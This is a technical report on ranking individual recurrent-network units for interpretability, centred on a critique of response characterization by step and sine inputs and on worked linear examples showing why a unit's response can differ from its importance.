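# Ranking single neurons to explain the output of recurrent neural networks, and how far the rankings can be trusted

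## Recurrent units and what it means to rank them

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for sequences such as text, sensor readings or weather records. It reads a sequence one element at a time, and after each element it updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which feeds into the next update. Whatever the network retains about earlier elements has to pass through that vector. Each coordinate of the hidden state is a unit, which many papers call a neuron or a cell. A network may have a few dozen units or thousands. Training adjusts all of them together to reduce the prediction error, without assigning a meaning to any one of them.

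To explain what a recurrent network does, a researcher can score every unit, rank the units, and treat those at the top as the ones that matter. The score might be how quickly a unit reacts to a change in input, how far its value swings, or how much worse the network predicts without it. A unit can rank first by one of these scores and near last by another.

Hirschi (2026), in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, notes that language work has largely moved from recurrent networks to transformers, which process the positions of a sequence in parallel rather than step by step. He still uses recurrent layers to predict the moisture of wildfire fuels. In physical time series like this, recent conditions often matter more than distant ones, so gradual forgetting is an advantage. Much of the evidence about single units, however, comes from text networks from 2015 to 2019.

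### The equations

In its simplest form the network has two equations:

```
h(t) = tanh( W h(t−1) + U x(t) )
y(t) = C h(t)
```

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the vector of n units, and y(t) is the output. W is the n × n matrix of recurrent weights, U holds the input weights, and C holds the readout weights. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Most implementations also add a constant, the bias, inside the tanh. After training, the weights stay the same at every step.

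A unit can affect the output directly, through its readout weight. With a single output, unit i adds C_i h_i(t), and these terms sum exactly to y(t). A unit can also act indirectly, through column i of W, because its current value changes the other units at the next step and, through them, later outputs. The indirect effect has no equally simple sum, because every step applies another tanh. So a unit with a readout weight of zero may still matter a good deal through its effect on other units.

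Simple networks of this kind are hard to train on long sequences. Training traces an error back through the steps by multiplying derivatives, and a long product of such factors tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get round this. Alongside the hidden state it has a cell state c(t), which three multipliers between 0 and 1, the gates, regulate:

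```
i(t) = σ( W_i h(t−1) + U_i x(t) + b_i )       input gate
f(t) = σ( W_f h(t−1) + U_f x(t) + b_f )       forget gate
o(t) = σ( W_o h(t−1) + U_o x(t) + b_o )       output gate
g(t) = tanh( W_g h(t−1) + U_g x(t) + b_g )    candidate value
c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)            cell state
h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh( c(t) )                    hidden state
```

The function σ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate sets the fraction of the old cell value that is kept at each step, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The input gate sets how much of the candidate value enters the cell. The output gate sets how much of the cell value passes into h(t), and therefore how much reaches the readout and the other units.

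*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes how the gates would work together in a cell that stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular until the verb arrives. The input gate should open at the subject and then shut, so that later nouns cannot overwrite the value. The forget gate should clear the old contents at the subject and stay near 1 afterwards, and the output gate should open just before the verb.

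Every gate receives the whole of h(t−1), as Hirschi points out, so cells influence one another even though no cell state feeds directly into the cell state of another unit. Any test that studies a cell outside its network leaves out this influence.

### How long a cell holds a value

Suppose the input gate is shut and the forget gate stays at a constant value f. Then c(t) = f c(t−1), and after k steps the cell holds f^k of its starting value. Since f^k = e^(k ln f), the decay is exponential, with time constant

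T = −1 / ln f,

the number of steps in which the value falls to 1/e, about 37%, of where it began. For f = 0.95, ln f is −0.0513 and T is 19.5 steps; the cell loses half its value in about 13.5. Close to 1, small differences in f make large differences in T: a gate at 0.9 gives 9.5 steps and a gate at 0.99 gives 99.5.

The idea of estimating memory range from the gates goes back to Tallec and Ollivier (2018), who pointed out in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* that a gate's bias largely fixes the order of magnitude of its values. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) then derived a timescale for each unit from its forget-gate bias alone, T = 1 / ln(1 + e^(−b_f)). The derivation sets the input to zero and assumes that the hidden state has no effect on the forget gate or the candidate value.

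For a running network, Mahto and colleagues average the forget gate over test sequences and put the mean into the same formula. This gives only an estimate, because the fraction of the cell's contents that survives is the product of the successive gate values, and a power of their mean can greatly overstate that product. For example, a gate that is 1 for nine steps and 0 on the tenth has a mean of 0.9 and an estimated time constant of 9.5 steps, but it empties the cell completely every ten steps.

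### Early searches for telling units

The search for single units with a readable role began with visualization. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed until the next newline, in effect tracking line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose in value with the code's indentation.

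The quotation cell kept its signal for about 230 characters, although training traced errors back over only 100. A cell that receives no new input needs a forget gate of about 0.996 to lose no more than a factor of e over 230 steps. Karpathy and colleagues found forget gates that were almost always above 0.9 and described those cells as nearly perfect integrators. The 0.9 threshold is rather loose for that description, since a gate at 0.9 has a time constant of under ten characters.

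A year later, *LSTMVis* (2016) introduced a tool for the same kind of search. The user selects a stretch of text and looks for units that stay active across it. In a test on an artificial language of parentheses nested at most four deep, several units appeared to follow the nesting level. Such pictures show that a unit's value tracks something in the text, but not whether predictions would get worse without the unit.

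The best-known case is the "sentiment unit" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in over 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's final cell states to separate positive from negative reviews, and one unit stood out. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the reviews mostly had the matching sentiment. They concluded that this unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

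Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the same weights but deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. On IMDB it fell by half a point, to 91.77%. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets classified the Treebank better than the sentiment unit did by itself. The sentiment unit carries the information, but so do many other units. Because of this redundancy, the inference from 92.30% and 92.88% does not hold, since a high score for one unit alone does not show how well the others could do without it.

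The sentiment unit can steer generated reviews even if a classifier doesn't need it. The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Donnelly and Roegiest left the language model intact and retrained a separate classifier without the unit, while Radford and colleagues changed the unit inside the running model and looked at the text it produced.

### Three claims in one word

Researchers who call a unit important may mean that it responds strongly, that it carries information about some property, or that the output depends on it, and each of these claims needs a separate measurement.

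To measure how strongly a unit responds, one applies a known input and records how far or how fast the unit's value moves. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) do this for each cell in isolation, using a sudden step and a sine wave as inputs, and rank the cells by the result. They write that the size of the step response can "presumably" pick out the units that contribute most to the network's decision. The qualifier is needed because response measurements don't involve the readout weights. The link between response and contribution is therefore a hypothesis, which they test by removing cells.

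To measure the information that units carry about a property, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the property from unit activities, as in the sentiment work. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made early use of such supervised methods to study individual neurons in language and translation models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists some of the ways a probe can mislead. The probe may detect a correlated property, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. Later layers may never use the information it finds. A sufficiently flexible probe can also score well on noise.

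Setting a threshold on one unit carries little risk of fitting noise, but picking the best of 4,096 units brings that risk back unless the final test uses fresh data. Even then, a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the unit. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared probe-based rankings and found that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

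In this report, a unit is important to the extent that the network's output depends on it. Ablation measures this dependence directly by fixing the unit's activity, usually at zero or at its mean, and running the network to see how the output or accuracy changes. By fixing each unit of a language model at zero, one at a time, Lakretz and colleagues found two that store grammatical number. The choice between zero and the mean matters because a unit whose value hovers around 0.8 is never at zero in normal operation, so forcing it there disturbs the network beyond removing the unit's information.

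A unit's rank depends on the task as much as on the intervention. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes an image classifier in which removing one unit that responds to snow cuts accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. That loss would barely change the average accuracy over hundreds of classes.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show that replacing "important" with "necessary" makes a claim much clearer. If units that respond selectively to a feature are necessary for the best test accuracy, then ablating them should lower it, and an experiment can prove this wrong. They also point out that ablation disables a unit in a network trained with that unit present, so it cannot show whether a network trained differently would have needed such a unit.

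Attribution is meant to estimate how much an output depends on each unit or input without removing any of them. It divides the output among the units or inputs by a stated rule, often based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each one. The terms C_i h_i(t) are about the simplest example for units. A sound rule should give a score of zero to anything the output does not depend on, but Leavitt and Morcos report that many rules for scoring inputs fail this test.

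All of these methods can score one unit at a time, which suits some networks better than others. Lakretz and colleagues distinguish local, sparse and distributed storage by the fraction of units that carry a piece of information. In a distributed representation, the information lies in a pattern over many units rather than in any single one. Every unit may then score low even though the group is indispensable, and the order of the scores may mean very little. This is a real possibility in trained networks. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) observe that most units have no clear interpretation, even where a few appear to encode something meaningful.

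### Comparing two rankings

With two scores for every unit, say response size and loss of accuracy after ablation, the usual question is whether they put the units in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation answers it with one number. Replace each score by its rank, take the difference d between the two ranks of each unit, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of units and there are no ties. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. If one score ranks five units 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

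Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that tested attribution methods for images by resetting the networks' weights at random and comparing the attribution maps before and after. Many of the maps barely changed, so they could hardly have been explaining what the networks had learned. Rank correlation, though simple, was enough to establish most of this.

Spearman's ρ gives every position in a ranking equal weight, but people who use a ranking of units mostly read the top. In a network of 64 units, swapping the first and tenth lowers ρ only from 1 to 0.996. It therefore helps to count how many units two rankings share in their top tens, and to compare that count with the average for two random orderings, which is about 1.6.

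## Testing each unit in isolation with steps and sine waves

Engineers often test an unfamiliar circuit by feeding it a simple signal and recording the output. A sudden step shows how fast the circuit reacts and what value it settles at. A sine wave shows how much the circuit amplifies or weakens an oscillation and how long it delays it. Hasani and colleagues applied this practice, called response characterization, to the cells of trained LSTMs. Unlike searches for readable cells, such as the one that tracks quotation marks, this method doesn't require data that a person can read, so it can also be used on networks trained on stock indexes or carbon dioxide records.

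The method gives five numbers for each cell, so the cells can be ranked in five ways. Hasani and colleagues expected two of these numbers, the delta response and the sine amplitude, to identify the cells that contribute most to the network's output.

### Cutting one cell out of the network

To test a cell in isolation, one copies its input and recurrent weights from the trained network into a system that contains only that cell. The LSTM equations stay the same, except that h(t−1) now holds only the cell's own previous output.

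In a network of 128 cells, each cell's three gates and candidate value all receive 128 recurrent inputs, so every cell has 512 recurrent weights. A one-cell system can use only four of them. The other 508 carry input from the rest of the network, and without them a cell may look faster or slower than it is in the full network.

The cell then receives two test signals. The step is 0 for the first half of the test and 1 for the second half. The sine wave is x(t) = sin(2πνt), where ν is its frequency. Hasani and colleagues say they design both signals to suit the number of channels, range of values and main frequencies of the training data. However, both signals have a height of 1 in their formulas, and the text does not state the frequencies.

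The code is public, so the procedure is easy to repeat. The code page, *Response charactrization for interpretation of the dynamics of long short term memory*, lists an LSTM cell written in numpy (a Python library for numerical work) and a script that compares it with a TensorFlow version. The cell lacks the "peephole" connections that let the cell state act directly on the gates in some LSTMs.

### Five numbers per cell

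From the step response one computes:

- the settling time, which is the time from the jump in the input until the output lies within a 90% window of its final value;
- the delta response, which is the final output minus the output before the jump, with its sign.

From the sine response one computes:

- the sine amplitude, which is the size of the output's swing;
- the response frequency, which is the frequency at which the output's power spectrum has its peak (a power spectrum divides the energy of a signal among frequencies);
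- the input-output correlation, which is Σ (x(t) − x̄)(h(t) − h̄), summed over all T steps of the test, where x̄ and h̄ are the means of input and output.

Sorting the cells by each number in turn completes the procedure.

The calculations below require a cell's output to complete 90% of its change, which seems better than requiring it to come "within 90% of the final value". The latter is clear for a cell that rises from 0 to 0.8, which meets the requirement at 0.72. But a cell that rises from 0.5 to 0.6 meets it at 0.54, after less than half of its change, and the phrase has no meaning for a cell that falls to 0.

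The "correlation" that Hasani and colleagues compute is an unnormalised dot product of the input and the output. A correlation coefficient would also divide by the size of both signals, which keeps it between −1 and 1. If the output is a sine wave with amplitude A that lags the input by φ, the dot product over whole cycles is T A cos φ / 2, where T is the length of the test, while the coefficient would be cos φ. Their number therefore depends on amplitude and test length as well as phase, although they describe it as a measure of phase alignment. It doubles when the output swings twice as far or the test runs twice as long. A low value can mean either a lag of a quarter of a cycle or a weak response.

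The response frequency is also a weak measure, because it doesn't show whether a cell preserves phase or responds linearly. In the first network Hasani and colleagues tested, almost 90% of the cells returned the frequency of the input, which they take to mean that these cells kept the phase and transformed the input linearly. But an output can have the same frequency as the input and lag behind it by any amount. A cell driven hard into the flat ends of the tanh curve also turns a sine wave into something close to a square wave. That transformation is far from linear, yet the strongest frequency in the output is still that of the original sine.

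### A cell with its gates held fixed

A cell whose gates stay constant shows how the numbers hang together. Write v for the inflow at each step, which is the input gate times the candidate value, and let it jump from 0 to a constant value. After k steps an initially empty cell holds

c(k) = v (1 − f^k) / (1 − f),

which approaches v / (1 − f). It reaches 90% of this final value when f^k has fallen to 0.1, so

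k = ln 0.1 / ln f.

The cell needs 22 steps when f = 0.9 (k = 21.9) and 4 steps when f = 0.5 (k = 3.3). Before rounding up, k is always 2.3 times the time constant.

The slow cell also settles at a higher value. With an inflow of 0.1, the cell with f = 0.9 settles at 1.0 and the cell with f = 0.5 at 0.2. Other things equal, a cell that takes longer to settle therefore has a larger delta response, so the two measurements are not independent.

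The method measures the cell's output, which is the cell value c after it has passed through tanh and the output gate. Because tanh flattens large values, it can change how the cells rank. With f = 0.9 and the output gate constant, an inflow of 0.1 brings the output to 90% of its final value in 18 steps, compared with 22 for the cell value. An inflow of 0.5 sends the cell value towards 5, where tanh is nearly flat, and the output reaches 90% of its final value in only 4 steps. By settling time, the cell is now as fast as the f = 0.5 cell appeared to be. But when the inflow stops, its output takes 38 steps to fall to a tenth of its former size. A cell can therefore rank among the fastest and still hold a value for a long time, because the test only steps the input up and the score doesn't include the fall.

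Testing with sine waves also requires choosing a frequency. The table compares the two cells, using the cell value c and a sine-wave inflow of height 1.

| | f = 0.9 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to 90% of the final value after a step | 22 | 4 |
| Height of the response to a sine of 20 steps per cycle | 3.19 | 1.83 |
| Lag behind that sine | 63° | 16° |
| Dot product over 200 steps | 147 | 175 |
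| True correlation coefficient | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Height of the response to a sine of 4 steps per cycle | 0.74 | 0.89 |

At 20 steps per cycle, the slow cell has the larger amplitude but the smaller dot product, because its long lag reduces the dot product more than its larger amplitude increases it. At 4 steps per cycle, both its amplitude and its dot product are smaller. A ranking by sine amplitude at one frequency may therefore reverse at another.

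One step response determines how a linear device responds to any input, because any input is a sum of shifted and scaled steps and the device's outputs add up in the same way. An LSTM cell is nonlinear, so its response to a step of height 1 does not determine its response to a step of height 2, and in a real cell the gates also change with the input. Hasani and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the dynamics of an LSTM are broad and that basic test signals cannot capture them fully. They claim only that the measurements reach practical "sub-regions" of the dynamics, and they offer the tests in place of a formal proof that outputs reveal a network's internal state.

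### Measurements on four trained networks

Hasani and colleagues first trained a 64-cell network on sequential MNIST, in which a network reads a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit as a sequence of 784 pixels and then identifies the digit. They sorted the cells by settling time, and the first 20 were fast and the last ten slow. To see whether this order held in the intact network, they plotted all 64 cells while the network read part of a digit 6. The fast cells responded almost at once to changes in the input, and the slow ones somewhat later. This result is encouraging, but they compared the cells by eye and on only one image.

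About half of the 64 cells had a negative delta response. Hasani and colleagues call these cells inhibitory and the others excitatory, terms that neuroscientists use for cells that suppress or excite other cells. In an LSTM, a negative delta response means only that the cell's output falls when the input rises. If the cell has a negative readout weight, this fall pushes the network's output up.

An even split is also to be expected. Reversing the sign of a cell's candidate value and of every weight that carries the cell's output onwards leaves the network's function unchanged. If the starting weights are random and symmetric around zero, training favours neither version, so the sign of each cell is in effect a coin toss. The three other networks in the study had about 44% excitatory and 56% inhibitory cells. For a network of 128 cells, that split is within the ordinary range for 128 coin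 tosses.

The main comparison uses four networks of 128 cells each. One classifies sequential MNIST digits, two forecast the S&P 500 stock index and the carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and one predicts the secondary structure of proteins, that is, the local folding of the chain, from their sequences. These are the averages over the cells:

| Network | Settling time | Delta response | Sine amplitude | Dot product ("correlation") | Response frequency |
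|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | 6.96 ± 4.08 | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 9.83 ± 0.46 |
| S&P 500 | 5.62 ± 1.73 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 2.86 ± 2.19 |
| CO2 | 5.65 ± 1.64 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 9.83 ± 0.08 |
| Protein | 7.96 ± 6.65 | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 2.07 ± 1.21 | 10.36 ± 1.65 |

The original caption labels the second number in each pair a variance, although ± normally means a standard deviation. The table has no units. If the settling times are in time steps, a mean of 7 is very small compared with the 784 pixels that the MNIST network reads.

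The two classifiers have amplitudes of around 0.7 and widely spread delta responses, while the amplitudes and the spread are both much smaller in the two forecasting networks. Hasani and colleagues say they adapted the test signals to each dataset, so a difference between two rows may come from the networks or from the tests.

The table's protein row doesn't match the text. Hasani and colleagues write that this network's cells had the fastest dynamics, "i.e. smallest settling time", but the table gives it the longest mean settling time of the four. Its spread is also the largest, so perhaps most of its cells are very fast and a few very slow ones pull up the mean. A median would have shown whether this was the case. The mean dot product also seems inconsistent with the text. If more than half of the cells respond inhibitorily, as the paper reports, many of the 128 dot products should be negative.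 But with a mean of 2.07 and a spread of 1.21, at most about a quarter of them can be negative, however the spread is defined. The table may give the mean of the absolute values without labeling it as such.

### Larger networks

To study the effect of size, Hasani and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 320 cells from scratch on each of the four datasets and repeated the measurements. They report that the sine amplitude fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cells on all four. They conclude that each cell in a larger network needs to contribute less to the prediction.

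The 1/N rule cannot hold over the whole range, because a cell's output always lies between −1 and 1 and so cannot swing by more than 2. The mean amplitude in the 128-cell MNIST network is 0.73, so a strict 1/N rule would imply a mean of 2.9 in the 32-cell network. For the protein network, it would imply 2.7. In both cases the curve must be flatter than 1/N among the small networks.

The conclusion about contributions is also less secure than the measurement. A larger network could shrink its readout weights instead of the swings of its cells, so that each cell contributes less with no change in amplitude. Part of the fall may not come from training. Common software libraries draw the starting weights at random from a range that narrows roughly as 1/√N, so a 320-cell network starts with weights about a third as large as those of a 32-cell network. Running the same tests on untrained networks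 would show how much of the trend is learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of control to test image attributions, but Hasani and colleagues report none.

Settling times stayed nearly constant as the networks grew, and Hasani and colleagues infer that a network learns the time delays in its data regardless of its size. The paper does not exclude another explanation, which is that training barely changed the settling times. They would then look the same across sizes and much the same across datasets. By default, TensorFlow's LSTM adds 1 to the bias of the forget gate at the start of training. With no input and no feedback, the gate's value is then σ(1) = 0.73, and a cell with its gate fixed at 0.73 settles to 90% in 7.3 steps before rounding. The four means in the table range from 5.6 to 8.0. This explanation is only a suspicion, because the paper does not state the starting bias.

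The protein network was the exception, with settling times that dropped quickly as it grew. Hasani and colleagues found that it was heavily overfitting, or fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. They suggest that the added cells became specialised and in effect memorised pieces of the training set. If this is right, the settling times of a whole network might be a warning sign of overfitting. However, only one dataset supports this, and comparing the error on training and test data is a more direct way to detect overfitting.

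In all four datasets, the spread of the delta responses also narrowed with size. Amplitudes were falling at the same time, and when all the numbers in a set shrink, so does their spread. The narrowing therefore need not come from cells becoming more specific in how much they contribute, which is the supplement's explanation.

### The ablation check

To test whether cells that respond strongly matter to the network's output, Hasani and colleagues knocked out the cells of each 128-cell network one at a time. They recorded the share of wrong answers for the two classifiers and the mean absolute error for the two forecasting networks. They plotted these errors with the cells ranked by delta response and then by sine amplitude. They did not run this check for settling time, response frequency or the dot product, so the study does not establish whether a cell's being "fast" or "slow" is related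 to its importance. They also do not say in the text whether they set a knocked-out cell to zero or to its mean.

The predicted curve for sine amplitude is a rising line. For delta response it is a U shape, because the response keeps its sign and cells with strong responses therefore fall at both ends of the ranking. Hasani and colleagues report that the CO2 network matched both predictions. They write that removing cells with a large delta response or sine amplitude from the MNIST network reduced accuracy "dramatically", but the text doesn't say how large the drop was.

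For the stock network, they point to a few cells at the end of the amplitude order (120 to 128), where both amplitude and damage were high. In the order by delta response, they found more damage among cells 1 to 40 and 100 to 128, and they take this to confirm that the important cells lie at the two tails. Those ranges contain 69 of the 128 cells, more than half of the network, so the ranking does not narrow down the important cells much.

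Each curve shows a moving average of the ablation errors, and the caption's wording suggests a window of 23 neighbouring cells. Smoothing makes a trend easier to see, but it also makes a weak trend look strong. Suppose the correlation between a cell's position in the ranking and the damage from ablating it is only 0.3, which would make the ranking almost useless for judging a single cell. Averaging over 23 cells cuts the variance of the random scatter by a factor of 23 and leaves a steady trend nearly intact, so the smoothed curve would correlate with position at about 0.83. A single cell whose ablation is very damaging also raises the curve over 23 positions, which makes its harmless neighbours appear to matter too.

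Hasani and colleagues report no correlation coefficient for any of the eight panels, no random control, such as the same smoothed curve for a shuffled order of cells, and no repeated training runs. A Spearman coefficient for each panel, using the absolute value of the delta response, would have been far more informative than the curves. With 128 cells and no real relation, it would exceed 0.17 in either direction only about one time in twenty. Repeated runs matter because each network in the check was trained from one random set of starting weights, and one network can't show whether the relation would appear in another. A comparison with a simpler ranking would also help. Sorting the cells by the size of their readout weights requires no test signals, and the paper does not show that the step and sine tests work better.

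### The flat curve of the protein network

In the protein network, the error stayed the same whichever cell the researchers removed. Hasani and colleagues count this as a success. They write that the cells had scored about equally on the response measurements, and that the ablation verified this.

The table hardly supports the first half of that claim. The protein cells have a sine amplitude of 0.68 ± 0.22 and a delta response of 0.08 ± 0.54, close to the MNIST figures of 0.73 ± 0.30 and −0.04 ± 0.58, which led to the prediction that some cells in the MNIST network matter much more than others. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the amplitudes vary by 32% of their mean in the protein cells and by only 15% in the CO2 cells, yet the strong cells stood out in the CO2 network. The protein network therefore looks more like a case in which the prediction failed.

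A flat curve is also ambiguous without the error of the intact network, which the text does not give. If the curve lies well above that error, every cell matters about equally, but if it lies at the same level, the network can do without any single cell.

Redundancy would produce the second kind of flat curve. Suppose four cells each add 1 to the score of the correct class, and the closest rival class has a score of 2.5. If any one of the four is removed, the correct class still wins by 3 to 2.5, but if two are removed, it loses by 2 to 2.5. Removing one of these cells doesn't change which class wins, and neither does removing a fifth cell that does nothing, so only removing cells in groups can tell them apart. The share of wrong answers is especially likely to miss such differences, because it changes only when the removal changes which class wins.

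Overfitting might also flatten the curve. According to the abstract, the ablation analysis concerns test accuracy. Cells that have memorised parts of the training set may contribute a lot to predictions on training examples but not help on new ones, so removing them would not change the test error. The paper doesn't state at what size the protein network began to overfit, so it is unclear how far this applies to the 128-cell version.

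### Publication and later use

Hasani and colleagues presented the method in July 2019 at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Budapest, and the paper came out in the proceedings that September. The published abstract adds one word to the 2018 version and keeps the claim that the method can "quantify relationships between dynamical properties and test accuracy through ablation analysis".

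A year later, Hasani (2020) based a chapter of his doctoral thesis at TU Wien, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, on the conference paper. The chapter describes the ablations in nearly the same words as the 2018 account, again without a coefficient, a control or a repeated run. It also keeps the same interpretation of the protein network and the same caveat about simple test signals.

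Hasani's thesis contains a stricter standard for judging the method. It lists causality, meaning how changes to a network's parameters and elements alter its decisions, among the properties that an interpretation should examine. Step and sine tests don't change the network, so only the ablation provides evidence about causality in this sense. In another chapter, Hasani uses a different method to build a network with readable parts. To model an electronic circuit that supplies a constant voltage, he trains a small network on each aspect of the circuit's behaviour, such as its reaction to a jump in the load, and joins these networks with a further layer. Each part's role is known without ranking because its training data covered only that role.

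The thesis appears to be the only later work that uses the response measurements, and no other group seems to have tested them on its own networks. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code as created and last changed on 6 September 2018.

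## Why a unit's response can differ from its importance

A step test on an isolated cell leaves out the other units and the readout weights. Either omission can make the measured response a poor guide to how much the output depends on the cell. Two linear units are enough to show this, with numbers that a reader can check on a calculator. Without the tanh, the network's equations are

```
h(t) = W h(t−1) + U x(t)
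y(t) = C h(t)
```

### Two fast units can form a slow pair

Give each unit a self-weight of 0.5, and let each feed the other with a weight of 0.45:

```
h1(t) = 0.50 h1(t−1) + 0.45 h2(t−1) + u1 x(t)
h2(t) = 0.45 h1(t−1) + 0.50 h2(t−1) + u2 x(t)
```

When isolated from the network, each unit keeps half of its value at each step, so it settles in 4 steps, like the earlier cell with f = 0.5.

Adding the two equations shows that the sum h1 + h2 keeps 0.95 of its value at each step, and subtracting them shows that the difference keeps 0.05. The sum therefore takes 45 steps to fall below a tenth of its starting value (ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 = 44.9), and the difference takes one. The numbers 0.95 and 0.05 are the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which each step scales certain patterns of activity without changing their shape.

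The input weights decide which pattern a step of height 1 sets off:

| Setting | Steps to 90% | Final value of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 alone, u1 = 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Both units, u1 = 1 and u2 = 1 | 45 | 20 |
| Both units, u1 = 1 and u2 = −1 | 1 | 1.05 |

The isolated test gives 4 steps and a delta response of 2 in every case. In the full network the same unit may be eleven times slower or four times faster, and its response may be ten times larger.

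Neuroscientists face the same problem. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024) warn in *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* that the time constant built into a model neuron generally differs from the timescale estimated from its activity, because connections also shape that activity. In a linear network, the timescales follow from the eigenvalues. In the example, replacing the forget gate with 0.95 in the time-constant formula gives 19.5 steps for the sum, compared with 1.4 for a unit on its own.

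A nonlinear network has no fixed set of timescales. Zeraati and colleagues explain that timescales can be defined only around a particular state, by treating the network as linear nearby. Suppose we put the tanh back into the example and a constant input holds both units at 0.8. The slope of tanh there is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which in effect multiplies every recurrent weight. The eigenvalue 0.95 becomes 0.34, so a small disturbance of the sum shrinks to a tenth of its size in 3 steps instead of 45.

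### The same output from different units

A linear network can also exchange its units for others without any change in its output. Take any invertible matrix Q and set

```
h' = Q h     W' = Q W Q⁻¹     U' = Q U     C' = C Q⁻¹
```

The new output is C' h' = C Q⁻¹ Q h = C h, the same as before at every step and for every input. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) state in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* that, for linear systems in general, many sets of matrices produce the same map from inputs to outputs.

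Let Q rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that h1' = (h1 + h2)/√2 and h2' = (h2 − h1)/√2. Then W' has 0.95 and 0.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network now consists of one slow unit and one very fast unit that don't interact. In an isolated step test, the units now settle in 45 steps and 1 step, whereas both took 4 before. No experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart.

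The rotation also changes the result of ablation, so a unit's importance depends on the choice of coordinates too. Let all the input and readout weights of the original pair be 1. After a step input of height 1, both units settle at 20 and the output settles at 40. If one unit is held at zero, the other settles at 2, so removing either unit reduces the output by 95%. In the rotated network, removing the slow unit eliminates the output, and removing the fast unit doesn't change it.

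### Large swings with little effect

Suppose one unit swings by 10 and has a readout weight of 0.01, while another swings by 1 and has a readout weight of 1. The first moves the output directly by 0.1 and the second moves it by 1, so a ranking by amplitude puts them in the wrong order. (A swing of 10 is too large for a tanh unit, but swings of 1 and 0.1 give the same ratio.)

A unit's amplitude can be rescaled without changing its importance. Suppose we multiply one unit's value by 10, along with the weights that feed it from the input and from other units, and divide its readout weight and its weights to other units by 10. This is another change of coordinates, so the output stays the same. Unlike the rotation, it also doesn't change the result of ablation, because a unit set to zero stays at zero when its value is multiplied by 10.

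Multiplying each swing by its readout weight would not solve the problem, because a unit also affects the output through other units. Suppose the unit that swings by 10 feeds the other with a weight of 0.1, and the other has a self-weight of 0.5. A lasting shift of 10 in the first unit then adds 1 to the second unit's input at every step and eventually moves the second unit by 2. This moves the output by 2, twenty times the first unit's direct effect.

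Units' contributions to the output can also cancel. If the original pair has readout weights of 1 and −1 and equal input weights, a step changes both units by 20 but the output stays at zero.

Hasani and colleagues expected the sine amplitude to identify the main contributors to the output. It can do so only if the readout weights and the paths through other cells are roughly similar across the network, or at least unrelated to amplitude.

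### How the tanh function fixes the units

A good objection to the rotation argument is that real recurrent networks are not linear. The tanh acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the units' own axes from other axes. Applying tanh to the vector (2, 0) and then rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.68, −0.68), while rotating first and then applying tanh gives (0.89, −0.89). A rotated tanh network is therefore no longer a tanh network of the same form. Reordering the units preserves the form, and so does flipping their signs, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

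Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, proved that under certain conditions these are the only freedoms left. Their theorem covers networks without biases and requires the following:

- The activation function is odd and has an "independence property": no stretched and shifted copy of its curve is a weighted sum of a constant and other such copies, mirror images aside.
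- Every unit receives some input directly, and no two units have equal or opposite input weights.
- The network is observable, which means that any two starting states produce different outputs for at least one input sequence.

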